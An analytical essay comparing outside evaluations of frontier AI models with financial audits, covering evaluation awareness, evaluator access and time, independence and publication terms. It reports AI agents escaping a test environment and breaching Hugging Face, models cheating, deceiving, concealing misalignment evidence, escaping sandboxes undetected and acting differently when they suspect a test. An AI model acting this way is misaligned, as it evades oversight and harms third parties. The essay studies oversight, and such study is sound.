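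Testers don't always get the model that customers get. Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, but Anthropic gave Apollo Research early checkpoints of Opus 4.6, and UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. Testing an early checkpoint gives the developer time to act on the findings, and removing the safeguards shows what the model could do if somebody defeated them. But further training, new tools or new instructions can change the model's behaviour. Auditors have a similar gap between the end of the financial year and the day they sign their opinion, and their standards require them to look for important events in between. A board could at least ask which checkpoint the evaluator tested and what the developer has changed since.

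The last difference is timing. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR argued that testing before release borrows its logic from products like cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer. Crash-testing a car before sale makes sense because an unsold car hurts nobody. But a powerful model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it. Thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, and agents could pursue their own goals while the company uses them for research.

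METR called testing before release likely necessary but insufficient. At a minimum, it wanted developers to forecast capabilities before training and to test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use. Anthropic has since moved some way in this direction. Its August risk report describes a review before internal deployment, and several of the report's claims concern harm from use inside the company. METR now proposes to examine developers' internal incidents and whether their internal agents could get away with causing serious harm.

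### Evaluation awareness

Evaluators have to consider whether a model behaves differently during a test, as auditors know managers do during an audit. 凤凰网科技 reports that in UK AISI's December research, in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

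The 96% figure is alarming, but it is easy to read too much into it. A model can consider that it is being tested without believing it, and can believe it without behaving differently. If a model suspected a test just as often in ordinary use, and behaved the same way whatever it suspected, its test results would still be sound. The evaluator needs to know how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour and how often the model suspects a test in real work.

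Anthropic has measured something nearer to this. It used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, to look for cases in which awareness of a test shaped an actual choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the results from the company's system card:

| Model | Audit transcripts in which test awareness shaped a choice |
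|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because a separate AI model did the scoring. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of evaluation awareness's effect on behaviour. That seems fair, because if awareness changed a choice in 43% of transcripts, a reader wants to know whether the model would have behaved worse without it. In its August risk report, Anthropic listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than it believes.

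A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, but it may also behave worse because it thinks nothing is real. UK AISI investigated why Mythos 5 had attacked real people in its hacking test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers, and recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning treats the situation as a simulation. Evaluators therefore have to discount a good result if the model thought it was in a test,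 but developers can't dismiss a bad result for that reason.

According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research saw so much awareness of testing in early checkpoints of Opus 4.6 that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. An auditor in that position would disclaim an opinion. Apollo's reaction was creditable, but it left whoever was deciding on the release with little evidence from Apollo about alignment.

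### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in what was meant to be an isolated environment. The AI agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents ran on a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, and that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

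METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, less than two weeks before the key events began. Did the evaluation show signs of behaviour like this?

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol gave considerable warning that agents might ignore the boundaries of a test, as they later did. METR had detected more cheating by the model than by any public model it had tested with the same set-up. It also passed on some of what OpenAI had told it about internal incidents: the model tried more often to deceive people or get around restrictions, and there had been attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment.

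METR, however, called the same facts a "reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment". It reasoned that OpenAI would probably notice worse habits in the model, because it had noticed and shared these fairly overt ones. METR credited, among other things, the company's extensive monitoring of its internal use of models. OpenAI later failed to notice a break-in at another company for a week.

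The incident doesn't refute METR's argument outright. METR was thinking of lasting tendencies, such as a model that systematically seeks power, and OpenAI might still catch those. METR also warned that a traditional pre-release evaluation can't establish whether models are just learning to evade the monitoring, because that takes deep access to the company's systems. But an auditor would have spotted a gap in the reasoning, because a list of the errors a control has caught doesn't show which errors it has missed. Finding those requires planting errors and seeing which get through, which is roughly what the October exercise at OpenAI did.

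UK AISI's December research gives a further reason for doubt. In a simulation with the weakest protections, Mythos 5.2 refused to try to escape its sandbox in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It therefore escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor saw only the model's actions, not its reasoning. The institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) says that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

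Before the Hugging Face incident, METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* cites media reports that OpenAI had been warned its approach to training could lead to something like this. OpenAI also had warnings of its own, since its technical report describes agents communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May and causing an outage in early July. METR's June summary doesn't recognisably describe the May episode.

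Directors may be most uncomfortable that the harm came from a test inside the company, with no launch decision at stake. METR's June conclusion about automated AI research could be correct and still have no bearing on the break-in. The second model was not for sale, and METR's public list of evaluations contains no OpenAI model later than GPT-5.6 Sol. A board that requested and read an outside evaluation before every release would have had no report on what went wrong, but it would have had good reason to ask how OpenAI contained such a model when testing it with fewer safeguards.

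### What an audit could not have found

Defenders of evaluations reply, with good reason, that evaluators find out what the system can do and auditors don't. Inspecting Anthropic's records would not have uncovered how Mythos 5 behaved in UK AISI's test unless somebody had already run a similar test and written it down. Similarly, a flawless audit of OpenAI in June could have confirmed that the company had followed its framework, and the agents would still have broken out in July.

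The reply is right about what audits can't do, and that is a good reason for a board to want evaluations even if it could also get an audit. But it doesn't show that a board can rely on an evaluation as it relies on an auditor's opinion. Auditors of a company with a large pension scheme divide the work in much the same way. They can't calculate what the company will owe its pensioners over the next 40 years, so an actuary estimates it, and the estimate becomes part of the evidence for the auditor's opinion. The auditor still has to consider whether the actuary's assumptions are reasonable and the data complete. Somebody would have to do the same with an evaluator's results before signing an opinion on a risk report.

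## Access and time as limits on the evaluator's evidence

An auditor who relies on an actuary's estimate has to make sure the actuary had complete data. British company law helps by giving auditors the right to see a company's books and demand explanations from its staff. Evaluators of AI models mostly see what the developer agrees to show them, for as long as it agrees. The developer therefore largely determines whether they can gather sufficient evidence, the second of the five conditions.

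### What each kind of access can rule out

A developer can give evaluators access to its model, staff and internal systems, and to information about the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to the model and to information into levels, and treats time as a third dimension.

With black-box access, the evaluator can send prompts and read the answers, perhaps along with the chain of thought, but can't look inside the model. This is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous. If the developer also provides a version without the usual refusals, testing it gives a fair idea of what the model would do for a skilled user who got past them. But nobody can try every prompt. For example, black-box tests have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which can make a model misbehave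 only when the prompt contains a particular phrase.

Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on the evaluator's own examples. A model that does badly on virology questions may lack the knowledge, or it may be refusing or holding back. If it still does badly after training on a set of good answers, the evaluator has a much better reason to think it lacks the knowledge.

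Grey-box access can also include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next word and can greatly reduce the number of runs an evaluator needs. For example, a model might have a 1 in 100,000 chance of beginning its answer to a forbidden request with "Yes". By the arithmetic in the last section, an evaluator who can only sample answers needs about 300,000 clean runs to put a 95% upper bound at that level. The log-probabilities show the figure after a single query. This works best for short answers, because an agent that works for hours can misbehave in countless ways, and nobody can add up the probabilities of them all.

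With white-box access, the evaluator can see everything, including the activations, the numbers that pass through the model as it works. Evaluators can train probes on these to look for signs that the model is lying or underperforming on purpose. Charnock and colleagues think this would allow the most accurate evaluations, but in January 2026 they wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried it on a closed model. The evidence that it helps comes from models whose weights anyone can download. Also, when a probe finds no lying, the reason might be that the probe works poorly.

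They combine the dimensions into three access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including the chain of thought and versions without safeguards | Topics in the training data, the model's instructions, the developer's statements about its own tests | At least 20 business days | Find the obvious dangers |
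| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning and log-probabilities | Adds detailed methods behind the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Draw out hidden capabilities and put the safeguards under real pressure |
| AL3 | Adds activations and full access to the filters that block dangerous requests | Adds full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Test the limits of the model's capabilities and check the developer's reported results |

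The lowest level might suit a minor update, and the highest might suit a model far more capable than the last one. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly achievable for developers today. They match AL1 to what the EU's Code of Practice calls "best practice", but this is their own reading of the Code, and it overstates what developers actually do. METR had 10 business days with Opus 5.5, which is less time than AL1 requires.

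More of one kind of access doesn't always make up for less of another, or for a lack of time. Complete documentation of the training data won't reveal a backdoor to an evaluator who can only send prompts, and deep access is of little use to an evaluator who has only a week. But log-probabilities can partly compensate for a short test, because they give precise results from fewer runs.

These levels barely cover access to staff and internal systems because they are for tests of dangerous capabilities. That access matters for other questions, such as whether the company's monitoring works. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, it read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. Anthropic has since expanded METR's access, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*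 (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

### How long evaluators get

Charnock and colleagues write that with three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run the tests they already have but can't design new ones, build a harness for the model or repeat tests that went wrong. More computing power lets an evaluator run thousands of tests at once, but people still have to work out what the results mean. With GPT-5.6 Sol, somebody had to find the cases where the model cheated, and METR's estimate of the time horizon varied more than twentyfold depending on how it treated them.

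The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed, with quotations from the system cards and METR's reports. (Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it.) The table adds METR's test of Opus 5.5 and converts each period to approximate business days:

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Disclosed period | Business days, roughly |
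|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" | 15 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Under a week | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 |
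| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | 10 |

OpenAI put the figure for o3 at 15 days, and METR put it at three weeks. The figures match if OpenAI was counting working days.

The EU's Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. None of the ten tests lasted that long, and six lasted about six business days or less. The test of GPT-5 came closest. METR received its first version of the model on 10 July 2025, exactly four weeks before the release, but had to share preliminary results on 1 August.

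These are only the tests with a published duration, so other evaluators may have had longer. Ten tests by three organisations are also too few to establish a trend. Still, they give no sign that evaluators get more time as models become more capable and harder to test.

The United States introduced a voluntary framework in 2026 under which the government can test models up to 30 days before release. This is a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model three days before launch would still be within the limit. The European Code instead sets a minimum, of nearly the same length, since 30 calendar days contain about 21 business days.

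AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside evaluations, states that evaluating a substantially novel system often requires twenty business days. A minor update presumably needs less time, and a question nobody has yet worked out how to test presumably needs more.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave Apollo Research a first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, and released the model on 5 February. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest. Apollo expected that the experiments needed to get around the model's awareness of being tested would take a long time, and decided not to give any formal assessment.

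Apollo's decision closely resembles an auditor's disclaimer of opinion. The gap in its evidence was pervasive, because a model's ability to recognise tests could distort every result about its alignment, whereas a disputed warehouse affects one line of the accounts. Apollo could have published the reassuring scores with a caveat, but it declined to draw a conclusion, as an auditor should.

The cause was partly the model's awareness of tests, which would have been a problem on any schedule, and partly a lack of time. As far as anyone has reported, Anthropic did not refuse Apollo any documents, but it did choose the release date. When a financial auditor needs another month to settle something fundamental, the company generally has to publish its accounts late or do without a clean opinion.

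Anthropic did not face that choice. To its credit, it reported Apollo's decision in the system card, and it released the model. A disclaimer of opinion on a listed company's accounts would have been an emergency for the board, but Apollo's decision took up a few lines in a long document. A director who counted the outside organisations involved might even have been reassured by Apollo's name.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

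METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic shows what an evaluator can do with far more access and time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, just over eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. That is roughly 1,100 hours of work. The audit of a large listed company takes many times as many hours, though it covers far more than one question.

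METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests but gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR did not try out the unreleased models itself and had not asked to. It worked from records and explanations, much more like an auditor than a tester.

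The main published measurement of whether progress has sped up uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR found that this number rose about 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the real uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not, for instance, the choice of which models to include. When METR varied its assumptions, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

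METR combined these figures with the other evidence it had seen and estimated roughly a doubling, with wide uncertainty. Most but not all of the team shared this estimate. It uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline and covers only "well-specified" tasks, meaning those that a computer program or another model can grade. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned progress on messier work might not have sped up as much.

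METR could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but it relied on judgement to estimate how much was due to AI. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. In interviews, one researcher described trying far more ideas now that AI could implement them quickly, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which seems right, since a person who writes code 12 times faster may still spend the week waiting for a training run.

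Testing a finished model could not have produced any of this evidence. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models alone don't clearly show a lasting acceleration. The case for one is much stronger with the scores of models that Anthropic had not released, and an outsider with perfect white-box access to Opus 5.5 would not have seen those scores.

METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The main estimate doesn't depend on this check. But an auditor would treat the cancellation as a scope limitation imposed by management and would report it to the board.

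### Evidence withheld from the public

METR did see the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the published report, and was still free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. Bot Mutiny lists some of the redacted material: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more capability Anthropic gets from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could mark where a redaction mattered, and published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

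The index in the public report is compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly three times the old rate, but METR is more confident of a large acceleration than those numbers alone would justify. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the stronger case rests on material it couldn't publish. He may be right, but outsiders can't check. METR regretted that readers would have to depend so much on its judgement.

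Redaction makes the report more like an audit opinion, because the public never sees an auditor's files either. A reader of the accounts gets a sentence or two of opinion and trusts that there is evidence behind it. But PCAOB inspectors can check whether the auditor's files support the opinion, and no comparable body does this for METR. Until one does, readers of an evaluation lose more from redaction than readers of an audit lose from confidentiality.

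Unlike the public, Anthropic's directors can ask for the full version and question the evaluators about it. The redacted information belongs to the company they oversee, and Anthropic's reasons for keeping it from competitors don't apply to its own board. Prospective investors can't make the same requests, and Chan and Huamani note that METR did this work while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

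The public and private versions of a risk report can differ considerably. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, that version put the speed-up at just under a factor of two, and Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

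In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A director who had read only the public version of the risk report would have believed that Anthropic was safely below that threshold, and would have needed the private version to learn that the company itself wasn't sure.

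A fuller copy of the evaluator's report won't give the board evidence that the developer kept from the evaluator. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that METR had received some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, but not all of it. Directors might be able to get the rest from management, but then they would be judging it themselves, without an independent expert.

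Evaluators benefit from seeing both the redacted and unredacted versions of a report. Anthropic gave METR both drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR knew exactly what the public would not see and could consider whether the omissions made the published argument look better than it was.

### Taking the developer's word

Some facts about a model are very hard for an outsider to establish. For example, an evaluator might read a model's chain of thought to find out whether it is underperforming on purpose. This evidence is much less reliable if the developer trained the model to make its reasoning look innocent. The evaluator can ask the developer about this, but usually cannot check the answer.

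When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it formalised such questions in what it called an assurance checklist. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its capability measurements and its monitoring of the model's reasoning weren't misleading. Sato, a METR employee, wrote on LessWrong that the checklist's exact wording was redacted and that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions.

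Auditors do something very similar. Before signing, they obtain a letter in which management confirms, among other things, that it has given them all the relevant information and recorded every transaction. Auditing standards require these statements, called written representations, and if managers refuse to confirm those two points, the auditor has to disclaim an opinion. But under the same standards, representations are not sufficient evidence on their own. A manager who has hidden a debt could also sign a letter denying it.

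The letter is still useful because it forces managers to think about what they have left out and makes it much harder for them to claim later that they misunderstood. In the United States, it is also illegal for officers of a listed company to mislead its auditor. The consequences for an AI developer that gave an evaluator a careless answer are much less clear.

METR ran its own tests, had an AI model review GPT-5's reasoning for signs of underperformance, and used OpenAI's answers to support that work, much as auditors use a company's representations. But the test results could be trusted only as far as the answers could. An auditor can compare a letter about the company's bank accounts with the payments in its ledger. An evaluator that has only the model and a list of answers has no comparable way to check a statement about training. One with employee-like access might be able to check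 it by reading the training records or asking the engineers who ran the training. A board that receives an evaluation should find out which conclusions would fail if the developer's answers were wrong, and whether anyone checked those answers.

### Why developers limit access

Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access. The log-probabilities that save an evaluator 300,000 runs can also help a competitor work out a model's size and design. Researchers have shown that parts of a model can be recovered from its outputs. An evaluator may also hold a version of the model without refusals, or a list of weaknesses in its safeguards, which criminals would like to steal. An evaluator that works with several developers might unintentionally pass ideas from one to another.

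Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a longer evaluation takes up staff time and may delay a launch. They also note that a model may change so much over 20 business days that the evaluators will have tested something rather different from what the company releases.

They argue that developers can manage most of these risks with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, on-site rooms for reading documents, and limits on what each person can see. Evaluators can also study much of a model's internals remotely, through an API. This argument is persuasive up to AL2 but less certain for AL3, since nobody had tried white-box evaluation of a closed model when they wrote. The risks also depend heavily on the evaluator's security, and a small nonprofit may be an easier target than the developer. Having evaluators work in the developer's offices, on its machines, removes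 much of that added risk.

Competition and misuse are better arguments for redacting a published report than for withholding evidence from an evaluator bound by confidentiality. Anthropic makes a similar argument. It says it can't publish everything because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their reasoned conclusions. After METR's November report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details could show other developers how to go faster. Anyone worried about a race to build more powerful AI should take that argument seriously, even though the secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead.

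A board can judge for itself whether more testing is worth delaying a release. Two more weeks may lose a developer a great deal of revenue if a competitor is about to launch. Directors can reasonably decide that the extra evidence isn't worth the lost revenue, but they should know that they are making that choice.

### Assessments that don't wait for a launch

Auditors examine a company's accounts every year, regardless of its product launches. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic weren't tied to a launch either, and AI risk more generally could be evaluated the same way. Evaluators could take as long as the question required, since no launch would depend on when they finished. They could examine models the company was using only internally, where the Hugging Face break-in began. If the same people came back every year, they would already know how the company's systems worked. METR's *November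 2025 progress report* (2025) included a related aim for 2026, to track models' unintended behaviour systematically over time.

The main objection is that such reports go out of date quickly. If Anthropic now makes two years' progress in one, a yearly assessment covers about as much change as an assessment every two years would have covered before. The company might train and release several models between assessments. A launch also gives a board leverage that a fixed date doesn't, because the directors can refuse to approve the launch if the evidence is poor.

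Auditors deal with a milder form of this problem by combining a full annual audit with quicker reviews of the quarterly accounts. A board could similarly ask for a long assessment of the company once or twice a year, and a short test before each release to check whether anything had changed enough to alter the assessment's conclusions. Ten business days might well be enough for the short test if the evaluators already knew the company from the longer assessment.

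## Independence when the developer chooses, pays or admits the evaluator

An annual assessment would free evaluators from the launch schedule, but they would still depend on whoever brings them in, which is currently the developer. A developer can have power over an evaluator by selecting it, paying it, controlling its access to models and staff, and approving what it publishes. An evaluator that is free of one of these controls can still be subject to the others. For example, METR takes no money from AI companies, but it needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model.

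Auditors would fail a strict test of independence too, because the companies they audit pay them. A fair comparison therefore has to start with the rules meant to make a paid auditor trustworthy.

### Rules for financial auditors

In the United States, many of these rules come from the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron collapsed. Under the Act, a listed company's audit committee, rather than its managers, chooses the auditor, sets the fee and oversees the work. The committee's members are directors who aren't executives and who take no fees from the company apart from their pay as directors. The company still pays the auditor, but the auditor answers to people whose own work it isn't checking.

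The Act also limits the other services an auditor may sell to a client. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services, so Andersen risked losing much more than the audit fee if it disagreed with Enron. An auditor may no longer keep a client's books, design its financial systems, value its assets or run its internal audit. It may still give most kinds of tax advice if the client's audit committee approves.

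Other rules apply to individual auditors. The partner who leads an audit must step down from it after five years, though in the United States the firm can stay for decades. A firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that audit within the past year. Members of an audit team who start discussing a job with the client must tell their firm, which then removes them from the audit.

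A listed company that drops its auditor must also announce the change within four business days and disclose any serious recent disagreements with the auditor. The auditor writes a public letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account.

None of this stops an auditor from wanting to keep a client. But an investor can look up the fees and how long the firm has audited the company, and will usually find out if the two part on bad terms.

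### Who pays the evaluators

METR mostly avoids the problem of being paid by the developers it evaluates. It can't accept donations even from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. Developers do give it free tokens (the units of text they charge for), which it uses in its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. These tokens are a kind of payment, but METR has raised enough from donors that it could presumably buy many of them.

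Apollo Research asks developers for a fair market price. To protect its independence, it refuses fees that depend on the outcome and takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It also keeps anyone with a financial interest in a developer out of that developer's evaluation.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and some decline. It never makes payment depend on the results. That rule is important but a fairly weak protection. Auditors' fees don't depend on their opinions either, and both auditors and assessors still face pressure because a client can withhold the next contract without giving a reason.

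Donations can create a milder version of the same problem. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, had done no paid evaluations when it last updated its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, and it received no money from AI developers themselves in 2025. But according to the policy, 32% of Transluce's revenue that year came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all of which METR would have had to refuse.

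For comparison, the international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards when one listed client supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years in a row. Transluce's case is a little different, because separate donors can't easily act together to punish it for a harsh report. Still, donors who own shares in Anthropic can give more when the company does well.

The most awkward arrangement so far is probably Anthropic's with Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments use AI. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), evaluators led by Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will work inside Anthropic, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic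 said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

On the day of that announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). One of its conditions is that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture and Anthropic had formed a joint business group in December 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's corporate clients, so Accenture doesn't seem to meet it. An American auditor couldn't have a business relationship like that with a client. (Many of those who signed the letter run evaluation organisations that compete with Accenture for this work, which doesn't make the condition a bad one.)

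The government institutes in the UK and the US are publicly funded, so they do not need developers' money, but they still depend on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models. They also answer to politicians, who may want AI companies to invest in the country or may be buying the companies' models.

### Selection and admission

An evaluator's dependence on the developer for access is harder to remove than its dependence on the developer for payment. A donor or a government can pay an evaluator of OpenAI in the company's place, but only OpenAI can give the evaluator access.

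Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December 2026, Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI and study its alignment tests. They can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

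Any company would want to screen outsiders for security before showing them its most valuable secrets. But a company that approves individuals can also keep out a known critic, and nobody could easily prove that this was the reason.

Transluce doesn't consider its access comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes OpenAI's pilot programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

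The hope of future access to a developer's models may influence an evaluator's current work even when nobody mentions it. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the AEF-1 standard can't deal with this influence. It is stronger than it would be in accounting, because a large audit firm has thousands of clients, while METR has piloted risk assessments with just five developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If one of them stopped cooperating, METR would lose a good part of what it exists to study.

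SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, goes further and answers no, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges is right about METR's formal position. Anthropic has since announced METR's place in its offices, so people would notice if Anthropic ended the arrangement. But Anthropic wouldn't have to explain its decision the way a company must when it dismisses its auditor.

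### Who approves publication

Evaluators have made the most progress on being able to publish their findings. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude entirely under non-disclosure agreements. It had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and it asked people not to describe the work as an audit.

By November 2025, several of OpenAI's assessors had published their own reports, after OpenAI reviewed and approved them. OpenAI described this as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy. But the contract excerpts it released require written approval before publication without limiting the grounds for refusal, and one treats the terms of the agreement itself as confidential.

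In October 2026, Anthropic still had the power to block one of METR's reviews or redact any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose this in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made small changes but kept all its conclusions.

Even an unused veto matters to readers, because they see only the reviews a company allows and can't tell how many it blocked. If Anthropic had used its veto, readers could not have read the review and might never have known it existed.

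Jurkovic and colleagues started work before Anthropic announced its new approach, so they expected different terms in future. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that, under the new approach, the six METR employees at Anthropic can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still redact non-public information. The terms for company engagements that METR published in October let it tell readers whether a company has redacted anything and whether any finding depends significantly on the redacted information. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of its own pilot.

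Developers also want time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. OpenAI included such a period in the principles it set out for assessors in September, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but less sense for a conclusion that the company's safety argument is weak. The open letter accepts redactions to protect things like security and intellectual property, but only through a process with a time limit.

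The terms differ considerably from one engagement to the next:

| Engagement | Who selects | Who pays | Who decides access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of a US listed company | Audit committee | The company | The company, but refusal can cost it a clean opinion | The auditor decides the opinion |
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI | METR's donors | OpenAI | OpenAI approves the text |
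| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic | METR, subject to redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | OpenAI, down to individual staff | Transluce's donors, with computing from OpenAI | OpenAI | Transluce, subject to redactions and only for released models |

Transluce's agreement covers only released models, which is a large restriction because an unreleased model took part in the Hugging Face break-in. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee will know more than the public. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. But OpenAI has the final say on access, and Transluce could win a dispute only if the committee were willing to overrule the company's managers.

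### METR's Frontier Risk Report

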